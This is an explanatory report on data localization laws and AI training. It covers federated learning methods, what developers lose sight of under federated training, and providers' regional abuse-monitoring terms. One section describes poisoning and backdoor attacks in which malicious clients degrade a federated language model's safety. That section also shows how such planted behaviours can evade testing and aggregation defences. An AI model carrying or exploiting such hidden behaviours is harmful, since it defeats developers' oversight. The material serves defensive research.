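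American users' data stay in Oracle's US cloud. In its announcement, posted by Silver Lake, the venture promises to "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US user data and to meet the security requirements of the Justice Department's bulk data rule.

How thorough this retraining is depends on its starting parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fortune (2026) describes the retraining as using only US data, although the announcement does not include the word "only". Fortune (2025) reported that, under the terms proposed in September 2025, the venture would receive a licensed copy of ByteDance's algorithm. If that copy included its learned parameters, the retraining would have begun with patterns from users around the world, and further training on Americans' data would weaken those patterns without necessarily erasing them. Starting from random parameters would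 remove them, but the system would have to relearn everything from American viewing alone.

TikTok's American venture does not seem to have released measurements from before and after the retraining that would show whether recommendations got better or worse. TikTok promised in December 2025 that American users would keep "the same experience as today", and Masnick, Bode and Gellis note that they never had to switch to a new app, but neither fact shows whether quality changed. A large drop in quality would be surprising, because TikTok has well over 100 million American users and the system can still learn from what they watch. The venture also has its data and computers in the same country, an advantage Tesla lacked in China until 2026. A similar rule in a country of five million people would probably do more damage, especially to recommendations for unusual tastes.

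### Gaps between languages and regions

Singh and Sengupta argue that rigid localization restricts developers' access to multilingual and culturally varied datasets. If the effect were large, models should do worse in the languages of countries with strict data export rules. Singh and Sengupta don't measure this, but OpenAI's published test results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, allow a rough check.

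OpenAI had professional translators put a large multiple-choice exam, covering subjects from law to physics, into 14 languages. The reasoning version of GPT-5 answered about 90% of the questions correctly in German, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, 88% in Swahili, and 81% in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap.

These scores loosely fit the amount of text available in each language, but strictness of law does not explain them. China has some of the tightest export rules in the world, yet the model did as well in Chinese as in German. Nigeria's conditional transfer rules resemble Europe's, which have not visibly held back German or French. English accounts for more than two-fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers train on, while Yoruba accounts for less than 0.01%. Hindi is an exception. It makes up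 only about 0.2% of the archive but scores almost as well as German, presumably because a model can apply in one language much of what it learned in another.

An exam like this would miss some of the harm that localization could do. It tests textbook knowledge, which public text teaches well, but barely tests what a developer would learn from user data, such as slang, regional accents or how people in Lagos phrase a question about a local bank. The exam was also written in the United States, so a model can score well in Hindi without knowing much about India. Tracing a gap to law would require comparing the same model's performance before and after a country restricted data exports, or comparing two languages with similar amounts of text but different rules. Nobody appears to have published either comparison. The claim that localization makes language models worse in particular languages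 is therefore plausible but unproven, and the largest measured gaps have a more obvious cause.

Some governments are trying to close such gaps by supporting domestic developers. India funds Bhashini, a translation platform for the country's many languages, and backs private firms such as Sarvam AI that build models for Indian users. A localization law does not by itself give these developers more data, because a foreign company that stores its chat logs in Mumbai does not have to share them. Computing power can also be a constraint. Singh and Sengupta model a country's control over its AI models as depending partly on a term $\theta D C$, where $D$ is its data capacity, $C$ is its computing capacity, and $\theta$ is the strength of the link between them. This term is an assumption, not a finding, but it matches Tesla's experience in Shanghai, where video was of almost no use for training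 because there was almost no computing capacity to process it.

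## How does federated learning train a model without moving the data?

Federated learning trains a shared model by sending it to where the data is stored and collecting only the resulting updates. Tesla, for example, could in principle have sent its driving model to a computer in Shanghai, trained it there on Chinese video and brought back only the changed weights, or parameters. Google researchers designed the method for phones, because people type passwords and private messages on them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, the algorithm from which most later systems derive.

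### Federated averaging

A central server coordinates the training, while the data holders, called clients, do most of the computing. A client can be a phone, a hospital or a data centre that holds one country's records. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current weights $w_t$ to some or all of the clients.
2. Each client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ records. It takes a small batch of records $b$, changes the weights slightly to reduce the model's error $\ell$ on them, and repeats this many times. Each change is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
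3. Each client returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$, or just the difference from the weights it received.
4. The server averages the results, counting each client in proportion to its records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

Suppose Germany has 300 records, Vietnam has 100, and the model has a single weight. After local training, Germany returns 0.8 and Vietnam returns 0.4. The new shared weight is $\frac{300}{400} \times 0.8 + \frac{100}{400} \times 0.4 = 0.7$. The server sends 0.7 to both countries and the next round begins. For a language model, the server calculates this average for each of billions of weights.

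If every client took only one step per round, using all its records, averaging their models would give the same result as one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. Clients take many steps to communicate less often, which let McMahan and colleagues use 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. The clients must start each round from the same weights. When the researchers averaged two digit-recognition models that started from different random weights, the combined model performed poorly, but when the two models started from the same weights, their average performed better than either model alone.

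### Secure aggregation

In plain federated averaging, the server receives every client's weights, although it needs only their average. Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals only the sum of many parties' values.

Suppose two clients hold the numbers 5 and 9. They agree on a random mask, say 3, which the server does not know. The first client adds the mask and sends 8, and the second subtracts it and sends 6. The server adds 8 and 6 and gets 14, the sum of 5 and 9, because the masks cancel. With more clients, every pair agrees on its own mask. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value looks random by itself. A practical protocol also needs a way to remove the masks of clients that drop out halfway.

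To get a weighted average, each client multiplies its weight by its number of records before masking. Germany's value is then 240 and Vietnam's is 40, and the server divides their sum, 280, by the total of 400 records to get 0.7.

Secure aggregation provides less privacy for two countries than for a million phones. If Germany knows the total is 280, it can subtract its own 240 to learn Vietnam's value, so the masks hide each country's update from the server but not from the other country. The masks also prevent the server from checking a single client's update for poisoned or faulty data.

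### Differential privacy

Even a correctly masked sum can reveal something about a person whose records strongly influenced it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result, achieved by adding noise. Formally, a randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set $S$ of possible results,

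$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, adding a person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the probability can rise by a factor of 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ by a factor of nearly 3,000, which is a weak guarantee. The term $\delta$ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, so it should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

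The noise enters training after the computer has worked out how each record would change the weights and before it changes them. For each record $i$ in a batch of $B$, the client computes a gradient $g_i$, which gives the direction and size of the change. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds up the gradients, and adds random noise from a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}$:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

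The client then updates the weights with $\tilde{g}$ instead of the true average. The limit $C$ keeps any one record from moving the weights far, and noise of strength $\sigma$ hides the small movement that remains. If one person has many records, the client has to apply the limit to all of them together.

Another option is to shorten each client's whole update once per round and add noise to it. On phones this protects individuals, since a phone usually holds one person's data. If the clients are three countries, hiding an entire country's contribution would take so much noise that the model would learn very little. Countries or hospitals would do better to add the noise during local training, where each person is one among thousands. The model still loses some accuracy, probably most on rare diseases and small dialects, because few people's records contain those patterns.

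### When countries' data differ

McMahan and colleagues call data "non-IID" when a client's records are not a random sample of all clients' records. Records from different countries are nearly always non-IID, because languages, road layouts and common diseases differ. The clients' updates then push the shared weights in different directions and partly cancel out, so training needs more rounds.

Long local training can also lead to the wrong result. Suppose 0.8 is the best weight for the German records and 0.4 is the best for the Vietnamese ones, but errors grow nine times as fast in Vietnam when the weight is wrong. The best shared weight minimises

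$$f(w) = \tfrac{3}{4}(w - 0.8)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 9(w - 0.4)^2$$

and this is lowest at $w = 0.5$. If each country trains until it reaches its own best value, however, the server receives 0.8 and 0.4 in every round and always computes 0.7. Averaging after every step would lead to 0.5, but that means sending the weights far more often.

In *Photon*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for language models by giving clients different kinds of text: academic papers, general web pages, Wikipedia and books. When all the clients took part in every round, training went much as it did with randomly mixed text. When only some took part, progress was less steady. Adding clients sped up training less than it did with mixed text, which the researchers attributed to conflicting gradients. These results are encouraging, but nearly all of the text was in English, and German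 and Vietnamese chats would differ from each other much more.

### Language models trained across distant sites

Several groups have now trained language models across distant sites. Sani and colleagues used four sites, in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) linked public supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that lets data centres continue training without waiting for one another. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), volunteers trained a model over ordinary internet connections and earned rewards through a blockchain.

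| Project | Parameters | Sites | Communication | Result against central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sani and colleagues | 7 billion | 4, in three countries | 64 to 512 times less than usual | Perplexity 13.8 against 16.6 |
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 3, in three countries | About 110 seconds per round, including saving the model | Perplexity 34.7 against 28.2 |
| Douillard | 12 billion | 4 US regions | Links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Average score 64.1% against 64.4%, in tests of Gemma 4 models |
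| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants per round | 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training | 67.1% on the MMLU exam, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B |

Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Sani and colleagues report that the federated model was better than the central one, which is surprising. Palanciyan and colleagues call the comparison improper because the federated model processed the same amount of text but took about eight times as many training steps, at a higher local learning rate. When they gave both methods the same number of steps, central training did better. It was also faster, taking under 6 hours compared with nearly 20 for a two-site federated run.

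Sani and colleagues partly answer this. Central training with the same small batches failed unless they lowered the learning rate, so the federated method made some useful settings possible. But their 7-billion-parameter federated model needed almost twice as much computing time as the central one. It finished sooner only because it avoided 97 hours of communication, assuming a link of 10 gigabits per second. The comparison also depends heavily on how well the central model is tuned. Palanciyan and colleagues cut the perplexity of their own central model from 28.2 to 24.5 by raising the learning rate. *Photon* is therefore good evidence that federated training works with 7 billion parameters, but weak evidence that it beats well-tuned central training.

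The gap with central training may shrink as models grow. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Google's system, reports that models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained on eight separate groups of chips matched centrally trained models at each size. The 72-billion-parameter model is harder to judge. Llama 2 dates from 2023 but learned from nearly twice as much text, and it scored higher on some tests, such as HellaSwag (84.3% against 80.6%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

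Communication now takes a fairly small share of the time if rounds are long. Palanciyan and colleagues found that exchanging and saving the weights took 32% of the time when each site trained for 100 steps per round, but only 3% with 2,000 steps. However, longer rounds let the sites' models drift further apart, especially when their data differ.

None of these main runs involved data that had to stay in one place. Sani and colleagues split one web dataset at random. Palanciyan and colleagues gave every supercomputer a full copy of the dataset and shuffled it so that no site would get its own set of topics. The volunteers downloaded public web text, and Google controlled all of its sites. The runs show that slow links between countries no longer prevent joint training, but they don't show how well it works when each country's data are different and can't leave the country.

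### FlexOlmo

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, avoids repeated rounds. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several parallel modules ("experts") and a router that chooses which of them process each piece of text.

The researchers first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner then takes a copy, adds a new expert beside the public one, and trains only the new expert and its entry in the router, keeping everything else frozen. Because all the owners train their experts to work alongside the same frozen model, the experts work together once combined, without any joint training.

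Federated averaging combines all participants' contributions into one set of weights, so removing one country's influence would generally mean retraining the model. FlexOlmo keeps the contributions separate, so data owners can train at different times, and whoever runs the model can later leave one out. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but performed about as well on other tasks.

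The full version of FlexOlmo has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which it uses 20 billion at a time. It averaged 52.4 points over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. A version with four experts scored 47.8. A similar model trained on pooled data scored 46.3 with the same computing power and half the data, and 51.5 with all the data and twice the computing power. Keeping the data apart lowered the score by up to 3.7 points, though the pooled model's extra computing power explains part of that gap. The "closed" datasets were stand-ins, such as news articles, code and Reddit posts that the researchers could obtain themselves.

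According to *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), freezing the shared layers works in pretraining but fails in post-training. An expert trained to use software tools barely improved until its owner could change the shared layers as well. This leaves owners with different versions of those layers, so the paper's method averages them, which brings back one step of federated averaging. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some full-size experts with smaller ones, which should leave owners with less to train and send.

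### What updates reveal

McMahan and colleagues warned that an update can expose the data behind it. In a very simple language model with separate weights for each word, training changes only the weights of words that the user typed, so the update reveals which words those were. In larger models, every record affects many weights, which makes the data harder to recover. An attacker can still search for text that would have produced the observed update, or test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which could by itself reveal that the person was a patient at a cancer clinic.

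Shi and colleagues measured a related risk, that a finished model reproduces its training text. They generated ten continuations from the opening of each of 10,000 mathematical documents. The expert trained on those documents reproduced 1.6% of them almost exactly, and the combined model reproduced 0.7%. A public model that was not trained on them reproduced 0.1%, because some text is easy to guess. A rate of 1.6% may be acceptable for mathematics pages, but not for doctors' letters. The owner of a FlexOlmo expert also cannot hide its weights in a sum, because the other participants need the expert itself. Shi and colleagues therefore advise owners of private data to train with differential privacy.

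### Whether updates are personal data

If an update is personal data, sending it abroad is subject to the same transfer rules as sending a chat log. The most direct guidance in Europe is the EDPS's *Federated Learning* (2025), written with the Spanish data protection authority. It advises against assuming that updates are anonymous. The organisation responsible for the data has to assess, case by case, whether someone could use what the participants exchange to extract information about a person in the training data. The paper expects reconstruction of the training data to be impossible in most cases and to recover only a fraction of it in the rest. It recommends secure aggregation, differential privacy or protected hardware as safeguards, but notes that none is sufficient alone. The paper is not binding and does not state official EDPS policy.

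Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, whether a model update counts as personal data also depends on who receives it. A company that only averages updates on behalf of several hospitals would have to judge them from the hospitals' perspective. Because the hospitals know whose records they used, an update might count as personal data for the company even if the company could not extract any from it.

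Federated learning fits storage mandates best. Russian records can stay in Russia, and the company has to notify the regulator only if a model update contains personal data. China's thresholds could cause more trouble. If an update counts as personal information, a company might have to count everyone whose records contributed to it, and a large training set would quickly pass the limit of 1 million people. Under the US bulk data rule, an American hospital that sent updates to a Chinese partner could be treated like a company licensing a chatbot that has memorised health data.

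Some legal obstacles remain even if every update is anonymous. Local training still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, so federated learning would have changed little in Meta's dispute over Facebook posts. It also would not have helped Tesla if, as Musk said, US policy kept the company from training in China.

### Where developers use it

Phones are probably the largest deployment of federated learning. The EDPS paper cites Google's work on speech recognition and keyboard prediction, in which phones train on what their owners say or type. It also describes medical institutions that trained a brain tumour model together because none of them alone had enough samples, and vehicles that improve shared models for recognising objects and planning routes. These models are mostly small and specialised, and the participants hold data that would be difficult to get any other way.

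Developers still train frontier language models mostly in central facilities. Douillard describes the usual approach as a tightly coupled system of identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation. *Agora* (2026) adds that such training relies on very fast connections and hardware that one operator owns. Google's distributed system can work with slower connections but still relies on a single owner's hardware, and it is designed to use spare capacity and survive hardware failures. The leading developers don't appear to have announced a frontier model trained on data that they could not pool.

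They have had little reason to do so because most pretraining text is public. That may change, since *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) predicts that the supply of public data will fall short of demand by 2028. Private records would then be more valuable, but their owners would need powerful hardware to train on them locally. Each participant in the 72-billion-parameter run had to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few hospitals have.

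## What can developers not see when training is federated?

Much of the work of improving a model depends on reading its training data, which a developer can do when all the data are in one place. In federated learning, the developer receives only updates and statistics. How much access it loses depends on who holds the data. Tesla could hire people in Shanghai to watch its Chinese video, even if its engineers in California could not compare that video with American footage. A developer cannot look at any data that are on users' phones or belong to independent hospitals.

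### What developers do with training data

*Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy et al., 2019) lists the tasks for which developers normally inspect examples: checking a random sample for obvious mistakes, studying the cases the model gets wrong, labeling examples by hand and looking for groups of people missing from the data. Developers cannot do any of these tasks in the usual way when training is federated.

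Developers also remove harmful examples from training data, and they can still do this in part when training is federated. A developer can send a filter with the model and ask each client to run it locally. But the developer cannot read the examples that the filter missed or wrongly deleted, and a dishonest client can skip the filtering.

Federated training makes it harder to trace a bad behaviour to its source. With pooled data, a developer can search for the training examples whose removal, followed by retraining, would make an error disappear. *Enabling SQL-based Training Data Debugging for Federated Learning* (2021) examines how to do this without revealing the clients' data, and predicts that companies will hesitate to deploy federated models until someone solves the problem. A server that keeps every client's updates might be able to narrow the fault down to one client, but secure aggregation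 prevents this by hiding the individual updates. FlexOlmo is an exception because its operator can leave out one owner's expert and see whether the behaviour goes away.

Finally, developers test models on examples held out of training. They can still use public or purchased examples, but not chats that must stay in Vietnam. *FedDebug* (2023) adds that the developer also has no labels, or correct answers, for the clients' data, so existing debugging methods do not apply.

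### Secure aggregation and corrupted updates

A developer that cannot see the clients' data can judge each client's contribution only from its updates. Suppose ten clients each send a value for one weight. Nine send 0.7, and one with corrupted data sends 9.7. A server that receives all ten values can discard the outlier or take the median, which is 0.7. Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum, 16.0, and computes an average of 1.6. The sum would be the same if all ten clients had sent 1.6, so the server cannot detect the outlier from it.

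Many defences against corrupted updates rely on comparing clients' updates with one another. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) describes a range of defences that need the full set of client updates in every round. A server could in principle compare updates while they remain encrypted, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, judged this too resource-intensive to be practical for the existing defences. The developer therefore has to choose between these defences and secure aggregation. Turning secure aggregation off lets it look for corrupted updates, but also exposes each client's update to attempts to reconstruct the data and weakens any argument that the updates are anonymous under European law.

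A corrupted update does not always make the model visibly worse. In an early experiment with image classifiers, Lycklama and colleagues showed that one participant could make the shared model misclassify one chosen kind of image in a single training round. Researchers call this planted behaviour a backdoor if the model otherwise works normally.

Language models are also vulnerable to clients that train on harmful data. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ten simulated clients and then gave it harmful requests. When all the clients were honest, an AI judge gave the model's answers a safety score of 75.8 out of 100. When three of the ten trained on harmful examples, the score fell to 14.8. The best of seven older defences raised it only to 20.6. The paper's own defence, a small classifier that detects updates produced by harmful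 training, raised it to 77.1.

This is an impressive recovery, but the classifier was trained on other samples from the same datasets the malicious clients used, so it might miss an unfamiliar kind of harm. It also needs retraining for each new model. It doesn't need access to clients' data, but it does need each client's update, which secure aggregation would hide.

Published results probably make defences generally look more effective than they are. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are hard to disrupt, and about 40% used simplistic attacks.

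Contaminated data can also reach honest participants, for example through public datasets. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested three defences in this situation. Two worked as long as fewer than half the participants had contaminated data, and all three failed beyond that.

Federated training between countries makes updates even harder to compare. Tao and colleagues note that older defences often assume that honest updates resemble one another. An unusual update from Vietnam may be corrupted, or it may reflect the Vietnamese language. A server that discards outliers could therefore lose the data that the developer used federated learning to reach. With only three countries, there is also hardly a majority to compare an update with.

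### Limits on the size of updates

A server can restrict a client's influence without seeing its update. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the hidden update $u$ is no larger than a limit $B$:

$$\lVert u \rVert \le B$$

The server discards any update without a valid proof. In the example with ten clients, a limit of 1 would have excluded the value 9.7. The corrupted client could have sent at most 1, which would have moved the average only to 0.73.

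This restores some protection against corrupted updates, but the developer still cannot see the data. In experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, a well-chosen limit stopped a participant from planting a behaviour in one round. It also largely protected the model's handling of common images against a participant who returned in every round. That participant could still slowly plant errors about rare images, because honest participants had few examples that would correct them. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, since a server that picks phones at random from a huge pool will seldom pick the same one repeatedly. Their reasoning does not apply when the participants are three countries that all take part in every round.

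The limit also needs careful tuning, because a tight one slows learning and a loose one gives little protection. The protocol in *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) needs three rounds of messages to add up the clients' updates, whereas the best earlier protocol with the same guarantees needs 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients, but each client does about 1.6 times as much computation. A malicious client can still send any false value within the limit, and the protocol's tested settings assume that at most 5% of clients are corrupted.

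### Federated evaluation

In federated evaluation, the server sends out the model for testing instead of training. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) describes a system in which each phone tests the model on data it kept out of training and returns only the scores, which the server combines into histograms. Apple built its federated system for evaluation and tuning and added federated training later, according to *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021). Hospitals also use federated evaluation. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* reports a competition that tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents.

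Federated evaluation lets developers test a model on held-out data again. It can show that a model does worse in Vietnam than in Germany, but not why, because developers still cannot read the cases the model got wrong. It also requires correct answers at each site. A keyboard app can check its prediction against the next word the user types, and a hospital may have scans that specialists have marked up, but a chat about a doctor's letter usually has no recorded correct answer.

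The scores are also noisy, because the server tests only some of the clients, their data differ, and privacy protection may add more noise. Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) found in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* that even small amounts of noise could make the best methods for choosing training settings no better than naive ones. Also testing the settings on similar public data improved the results.

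### Debugging with synthetic examples

Augenstein and colleagues proposed that developers use federated learning and differential privacy to train a second, generative model on the clients' data, and then inspect the examples it produces instead of real ones.

The researchers tried this on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They deliberately introduced a fault that joined the first two words of 10% of sentences into one. A developer watching only statistics would have seen a jump in unknown words but not its cause. With the fault, the generator's most likely "words" included "i have" and "i am", and the spaces in them showed that separate words were being joined. Without the fault, they were programming terms such as "regex".

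This only partly restores developers' ability to inspect data. The privacy guarantee in the experiment was weak, at $\varepsilon = 9.22$, though more users would strengthen it. Developers may also need several attempts to train a working generator, and each attempt weakens the privacy guarantee they can offer. Detecting subtle faults requires better generators. *Generating Higher-Fidelity Synthetic Datasets with Privacy Guarantees* (2020) found that crude synthetic images revealed inverted brightness but not rotated pictures.

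Rare problems are the hardest to detect, because differential privacy hides whatever only a few people contributed. A generative model trained with differential privacy would probably reveal a bug that affects every tenth sentence, but it would be a poor way to find one client's harmful examples.

### Counts without raw records

Developers can also have devices count things. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as federated analytics. Each device runs a calculation on its own data, and the developer sees only the combined result. A developer could learn how many phones had a certain error, or what share of chats in one country concern medicine. This restores basic checks on the data with fairly little effort, but the developer has to know beforehand what to count.

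Phones cannot run large models, which limits what they can recognise and count. Google therefore moved some of this work to servers with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading its contents. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which devices upload encrypted records, a language model inside the protected hardware summarises each one, and only totals with added noise leave the hardware. The researchers acknowledge that information may still leak through side channels, such as how long a computation takes. The privacy guarantee applies to each upload separately, so someone who uploads many records gets less protection.

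Google has since moved training for its phone keyboard, Gboard, into similar hardware. Phones now upload encrypted training data instead of model updates, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt the data. For a Japanese model, the older system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model trained this way with a third of its predecessor's privacy budget did about as well on measures such as typing speed.

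This design could ease the conflict between secrecy and defence, because a program inside the hardware could compare individual contributions without showing them to anyone. However, each phone accepts a fixed set of programs before it uploads anything, so a developer that discovers an unexpected fault cannot write a new check and run it on the old uploads. Google has so far trained only models with up to 10 million parameters this way, less than a hundredth the size of even a small modern language model. The raw data also leave the phone, so a developer subject to a storage mandate would presumably have to put the hardware in the country that imposes it.

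### Testing the finished model

A developer can test how a federated model behaves without seeing the training data. Federated averaging gives the developer a complete set of weights, which it can run on its own computers with any prompt. Tao and colleagues measured the drop in safety from 75.8 to 14.8 by giving the finished model harmful requests from a public test set, which required no client's data. They also scored the usefulness of its answers to ordinary questions, and those scores did not fall, so a developer that measured only usefulness would have missed the damage.

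Tests are less reliable when a bad behaviour appears only in response to particular inputs. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, contaminated data barely changed the model's accuracy on normal questions, so a tester would have had to guess which input to try. Centrally trained models can have the same problem, but their developers can also search the training data for suspicious patterns.

When a test reveals a fault, the developer can withhold the model or train it further on examples the developer already has. But if the developer doesn't know which data caused the fault, it cannot be sure that the next round of federated training won't reintroduce it.

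## What can developers see of their deployed models in each region?

A developer that runs its own model processes every request as it arrives, wherever the customer is, but it can later review only what it has kept in its logs. For business customers, what it keeps depends on the region, the model and the contract. Consumers, such as someone in Germany with a personal ChatGPT account, have much less choice about what the developer keeps.

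A developer's view of its deployed model can depend more on who sells the model than on where the customer is. Many businesses rent a model from a cloud company instead of from its developer. The cloud company then runs the model and usually does much of the abuse monitoring. If a German bank uses OpenAI's API on the default terms, OpenAI can consult its logs for up to 30 days. If the bank uses the same model through Microsoft, Microsoft runs it in its own cloud and does not share prompts or outputs with OpenAI.

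In 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google Cloud offered business customers these terms for abuse monitoring:

| Service | What the provider stores | Where | For how long | Who may read it | What still leaves the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Prompts, outputs, classifier results | No fixed region | Up to 30 days | Automated systems and authorised staff | No regional limit |
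| OpenAI API, European region | Usually no prompts or outputs, with exceptions set out below | Europe | Depends on the exception | Depends on the exception | Account and usage data |
| OpenAI API, seven regions with storage only | No prompts or outputs, except flagged images | Chosen country | No content to keep | Reviewers, for flagged images | Account and usage data; prompts during processing |
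| Microsoft | Samples of suspicious prompts and outputs | Customer's geography | No published limit | Microsoft staff, based in Europe for European deployments | Prompts during processing, if the customer chooses a global deployment |
| Anthropic API, most capable models | All prompts and outputs | United States | 30 days, longer if flagged | A few approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | Everything, for customers outside the US |
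| Google, most Gemini models | Flagged prompts | Customer's region | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | Prompts, if the customer uses the global endpoint |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and outputs | Customer's own cloud environment | Up to 30 days | Automated systems; staff only under Google's online terms | Not specified |
| Google, hosting the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models | All prompts and outputs | Customer's region | Up to 30 days | Google staff if flagged; automated tools of Google and the developer | Data shared with the developer |

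### OpenAI's regional controls

OpenAI offers regional storage outside the United States only to API customers it has approved for special abuse monitoring controls, which in most regions means either modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR). Both keep prompts and outputs out of the abuse logs, and OpenAI makes the customer responsible for its own users' behaviour. A Japanese insurer that only wanted its data stored in Japan would therefore also have its prompts and outputs left out of the logs OpenAI uses to look for misuse.

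In Europe, OpenAI accepts any of four arrangements, and under two of them it can keep content:

- Under modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI leaves prompts and outputs out of its abuse logs, but features that save conversations still work.
- Under ZDR, it also turns off the storage of responses, although a few features that need storage may still keep data if the customer uses them.
- Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, it keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. Automated systems may check this content, but staff may not read it unless the law requires them to.
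- Under Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and staff may read it. Retention of other content does not change.

OpenAI can impose the last two. It may notify a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer available with modified monitoring or ZDR. It can impose Safety Retention only if doing so is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". In every region, OpenAI also keeps images for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, even under ZDR.

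Regional storage covers only customer content. OpenAI may store and process account details, usage statistics, billing records and support requests anywhere. From these it could tell that a customer's traffic had tripled overnight, but not what the traffic was about. It is less clear how classifier results are treated. OpenAI describes them as metadata derived from content, and the two stricter controls exclude only content, so it could perhaps keep the results after discarding the content.

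Developers often store data in a region without processing it there. OpenAI promises to run models locally only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, and in the Emirates only for a few older models. In Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, it may process prompts elsewhere and store them there temporarily. So the Japanese insurer's prompts could leave Japan while the model runs, even though OpenAI would have no text to examine afterwards. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists the same three regions for running the business versions of ChatGPT locally.

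### Microsoft's reviewers in Europe

Microsoft keeps readable records in the region and reviews them there. Its monitoring system looks for signs of repeated abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs. AI models normally review the sample first, without storing it. Text that people may need to read goes into a separate store in the customer's geography. Reviewers can open it only if the system has flagged it or it is part of a suspicious pattern. After a manager approves access, they use a secured computer to retrieve individual requests. For deployments in the EEA, the reviewers are Microsoft employees who work there.

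This avoids the practice for which Ireland fined TikTok, because nobody outside Europe needs to open the logs. It does not protect the logs from a US court order.

Microsoft's customers can loosen or tighten these terms. A "Global" deployment lets Microsoft process prompts in any country where it runs the model, although stored data stay in the customer's geography. A "DataZone" deployment created in an EU country keeps processing within the EU. Some customers can also get approval for modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft stops storing data and having people review it to detect abuse. Microsoft may still check each request automatically as it arrives, and it can ask a customer to accept human review if those checks suggest serious abuse.

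Microsoft doesn't state how long it keeps the text it stores for reviewers. In a support forum post titled *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a customer, Simon (2025), quoted terms from September 2024 saying that Microsoft stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and asked why that sentence had disappeared.

### Anthropic's models in other companies' clouds

Anthropic's own API has no European region. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers can have a model run anywhere or, for 10% more, only in the United States. They can store data only in the United States. A European company that wants Claude to run in Europe has to rent it from a cloud company. On Google Cloud and on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several developers, the customer sets the region by choosing where to send requests.

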